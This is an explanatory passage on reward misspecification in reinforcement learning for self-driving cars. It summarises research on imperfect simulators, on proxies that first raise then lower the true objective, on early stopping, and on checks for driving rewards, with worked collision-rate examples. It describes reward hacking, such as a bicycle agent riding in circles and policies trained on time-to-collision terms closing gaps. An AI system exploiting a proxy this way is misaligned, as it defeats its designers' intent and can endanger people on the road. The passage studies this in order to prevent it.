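The same problem can arise when the reward is correct but the simulator used for training is inaccurate. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theorem to this case. If the ranking of policies by return differs between the simulator and the real world, and returns vary across policies in both, then among all stochastic policies there is some change of policy that raises return in the simulator but lowers it in the real world. Unlike with rewards, restricting the choice to a finite set of policies does not guarantee that a safe but imperfect simulator exists.

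The paper also limits how serious the conflict can be. If each step earns between 0 and 1 points, the limit depends on the planning horizon H = 1/(1 − γ) and on δ, the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulator and reality give to the same outcome of an action. Rearranging its formula gives

largest possible conflict = H (H − 1) / (H − 1 + 1/δ)

No two policies can then have opposite rankings in which both gaps exceed this number of points.

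With γ at 0.99, H is 100 steps and the highest possible return is 100 points. If the simulator's probabilities are never wrong by more than 0.001, the largest conflict is 9 points. With γ at 0.9, the largest conflict is 0.09 points out of a possible 10, because errors have less time to accumulate.

In log replay, the follower keeps driving at 30 m/s after an assertive merge, whereas a real driver would almost certainly brake. δ is therefore close to 1, and the largest possible conflict is about 99 of the 100 points, so the formula provides no useful assurance about a policy trained in replay. The actual conflict may be much smaller, because δ reflects the worst situation however rarely it occurs.

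### Why improvement can turn into loss

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically when a conflict will appear during training, which the theorem of Skalse and colleagues does not predict. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are the discounted frequencies of each action in each situation. These points form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners, and each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. A reward defines a direction in this space, and training moves the policy roughly in that direction.

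When the car faces each of its two decisions once and there is no discounting, the shape is a square with p along one side and w along the other. The target is still 3p + w, but the new proxy gives 3 points for braking early and 1 point for taking the short gap. This could happen if a reward includes progress but has no term for the driver behind. Training starts from a policy that makes both decisions at random.

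| Stage of training | p | w | Proxy | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Always brakes early | 1.00 | 0.33 | 3.67 | 3.33 |
| End | 1.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 | 3.00 |

At first the proxy and the target both rise, because the benefit of braking earlier outweighs the harm from more short-gap merges. Once p reaches its maximum of 1, the only way left to raise the proxy is to take the short gap more often, so the target falls.

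The angle between the proxy's direction and the target's determines how badly optimising the proxy can serve the target. Karwowski and colleagues calculate this angle after removing any part of a reward that no policy can affect. At an angle of zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically. In this example, the angle is 37 degrees. At any angle below 90 degrees, training that starts away from the edges improves the target at first. Early improvement is therefore weak evidence that a proxy is good, since a poor one can also produce it.

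Each new edge or face of the polytope changes the direction of training and brings another risk of loss. As training continues, it also tends to meet these boundaries more steeply, which makes a loss more likely. This fits the rise and fall of the reward-model curves, although the language models that produced those curves are too large for anyone to calculate their polytopes.

Karwowski and colleagues measured how often optimising a proxy first raises and then lowers the target reward in small artificial environments, including grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 situations. For each environment, they drew two random rewards, used one as the target and mixed the two in different proportions to create proxies. The target rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of their experiments. That figure depends on how many of the proxies were close to the target, so it does not estimate how often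 rewards written by engineers will fail.

### Stopping early and what it costs

If a designer can put an upper limit θ on the angle, there is a safe point at which to stop training. Karwowski and colleagues compare how much the proxy rises per unit of distance that the policy moves with the fastest rise possible in any direction. Training should stop when

current rate of rise / fastest possible rate < sin θ

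From that point on, some target within the permitted angle would get worse.

In the example, the limit is sin 37°, or 0.6. The ratio is 1 until the policy reaches the edge, then drops to 0.32. This is below the limit, so training stops when the target is 3.33, its highest value on this path. If the designer had wrongly believed that the angle was at most 15 degrees, the limit would have been 0.26, training would have continued, and the target would have fallen.

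The rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. It loses reward because it has to protect against every target within the angle, including many that would have kept improving. The losses tended to be smaller when the proxy was close to the target.

Stopping early also can't fix the proxy. The car in the example would score 4 if it braked early and always waited, but training on this proxy never produces that behaviour. To use the rule for a real driving policy, a team would need to estimate both the policy's action frequencies and the angle. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle with an expensive but accurate evaluation of the target, such as expert judgement. For driving, such an evaluation is slow because collisions are rare.

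### Eight checks for a driving reward

Some reward faults are visible before anyone trains a policy. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight checks for such faults and applies them to 19 published papers. Failing any of the first four checks shows that the reward has a problem, while failing any of the others is a warning that it might.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Example |
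|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Points for a way of driving rather than an outcome, without a guarantee that the best policies stay the same | Points whenever TTC rises |
| Preference order | The reward prefers a drive that people agree is worse | A certain crash beats staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more collisions than people would | Driving pays despite a crash every 10 km |
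| Learnable loophole | Training finds bad behaviour that the reward favours | The bicycle that rode in circles |
| Missing attribute | An outcome that matters has no effect | Driving direction in the first NAVSIM score |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome | Separate penalties for collisions and repair costs |
| Trial and error | The designer adjusts the reward until one algorithm drives well | Tuning weights by watching a trained policy |
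| Incomplete description | A paper omits the reward, discount factor, step length or conditions that end an episode | Results that others cannot interpret |

Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly used shaping, for example by rewarding a car for staying near the centre of its lane or keeping away from other vehicles. Knox and colleagues examined eight of these closely, and none separated its shaping terms from its true reward. By the same standard, a TTC penalty is shaping, because a short TTC harms nobody unless a collision or some other bad outcome follows.

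Whether a reward term is part of the target or only a proxy for it affects how it trades off against other terms. If fuel cost and collisions both belong to the target, a correctly weighted reward will be higher for a policy that uses a little extra fuel to avoid a crash. A lane-centre term doesn't measure an outcome, so a policy can increase it even when this works against what the designer wants. In one racing project, the car missed the best line because it was rewarded for staying near the centre of the track.

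All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error, adjusting the reward until the policy drove acceptably. A reward tuned this way may suit only the algorithm and training length used to tune it. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied in most detail, only one described its reward and training task thoroughly.

### The collision rate a reward accepts

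To check risk tolerance, Knox and colleagues compare a successful journey, a journey that ends in a crash halfway, and a car that stays parked. Let s be the share of journeys that must succeed for driving and parking to have the same expected return:

return of parking = s × return of success + (1 − s) × return of crash

At that point, the distance per collision is

(s / (1 − s) + 0.5) × length of the route

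The 0.5 accounts for the half-route that the car covers before it crashes.

Suppose a reward gives 100 points for progress along a 1 km route, subtracts 1,000 for a collision and gives nothing for parking. A completed journey earns 100 points, and a crash halfway earns 50 − 1,000 = −950. Driving and parking earn the same on average when the car completes 9.5 journeys for every crash, a success rate of about 90.5 per cent. At that rate the car covers 10 km per collision, and any policy that crashes less often scores higher than a parked car.

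For rewards of this kind, the result is the collision penalty divided by the points per kilometre. For CaRL, which has a deliberately small penalty of 1 point, the result is one collision every 10 m.

American drivers have very roughly one police-reported collision every 500,000 km. The 1,000-point penalty therefore makes driving worthwhile at 50,000 times the human collision rate. Matching the human rate would take a penalty of 50 million points. These calculations ignore discounting, as Knox and colleagues do, although nearly all the papers discounted future rewards in training.

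Seven of the nine published reward functions that Knox and colleagues could compare gave a higher return for a certain crash halfway through the trip than for staying parked. Even the strictest of the nine would allow a policy to crash 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States. The researchers assumed that alcohol multiplies the risk of a crash by 37, so this is 74,000 times the rate of a sober driver of the same age. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply.

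A lenient reward does not necessarily produce a reckless policy, since a policy that already drives well can still earn more by avoiding crashes. But the reward does not favour keeping a dangerous car off the road. Knox and colleagues also suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it as the policy improves, until it reflects the risk people would accept.

Unlike comparing whole journeys, the preference check reveals tailgating. A designer can compare two drives at a steady 30 m/s, one 38 m behind the vehicle ahead and the other 5 m behind. People prefer the longer gap, but a TTC term does not score it higher.

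### When an imperfect proxy works

Engineers can fairly reply that every reward is imperfect and many trained policies still work. Skalse and colleagues write that designers who take some care have usually avoided reward hacking in practice. Performance on the target never fell in more than 80 per cent of the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues. NoRD, one of the planners trained on the NAVSIM score, improved on nearly everything the researchers measured.

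*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI systems could cause catastrophes, notes that Goodhart's mechanisms do not make every proxy harmful and that stronger optimisation does not always reduce performance. However, it requires someone to validate the proxy under the same selection pressures and interventions that the proxy will guide. The relevant test for TTC therefore uses policies trained on it, at the optimisation strength the designer intends to use.

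A proxy is more likely to pass that test if very large errors are rare and are not concentrated where driving is most dangerous. A small angle between proxy and target also helps, which for TTC means including terms for the dangers it misses, such as close following. Limits on the policy can remove the remaining conflicts. For example, NoRD chooses only from paths that people have driven, and a safety filter can block gaps that are too short. If the policy trains in a simulator, the simulator's errors also have to be small compared with how far ahead the policy plans.

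All of these conditions allow some disagreement between proxy and target. Skalse and colleagues suggest counting a disagreement only if the loss on the target exceeds some tolerance, and giving more weight to policies that training is likely to reach. A TTC reward that treats gaps of 38 m and 37 m as equal would then pass. If it also treated 38 m and 5 m as equal, and training rewarded progress, it would fail because training would favour closing the gap.
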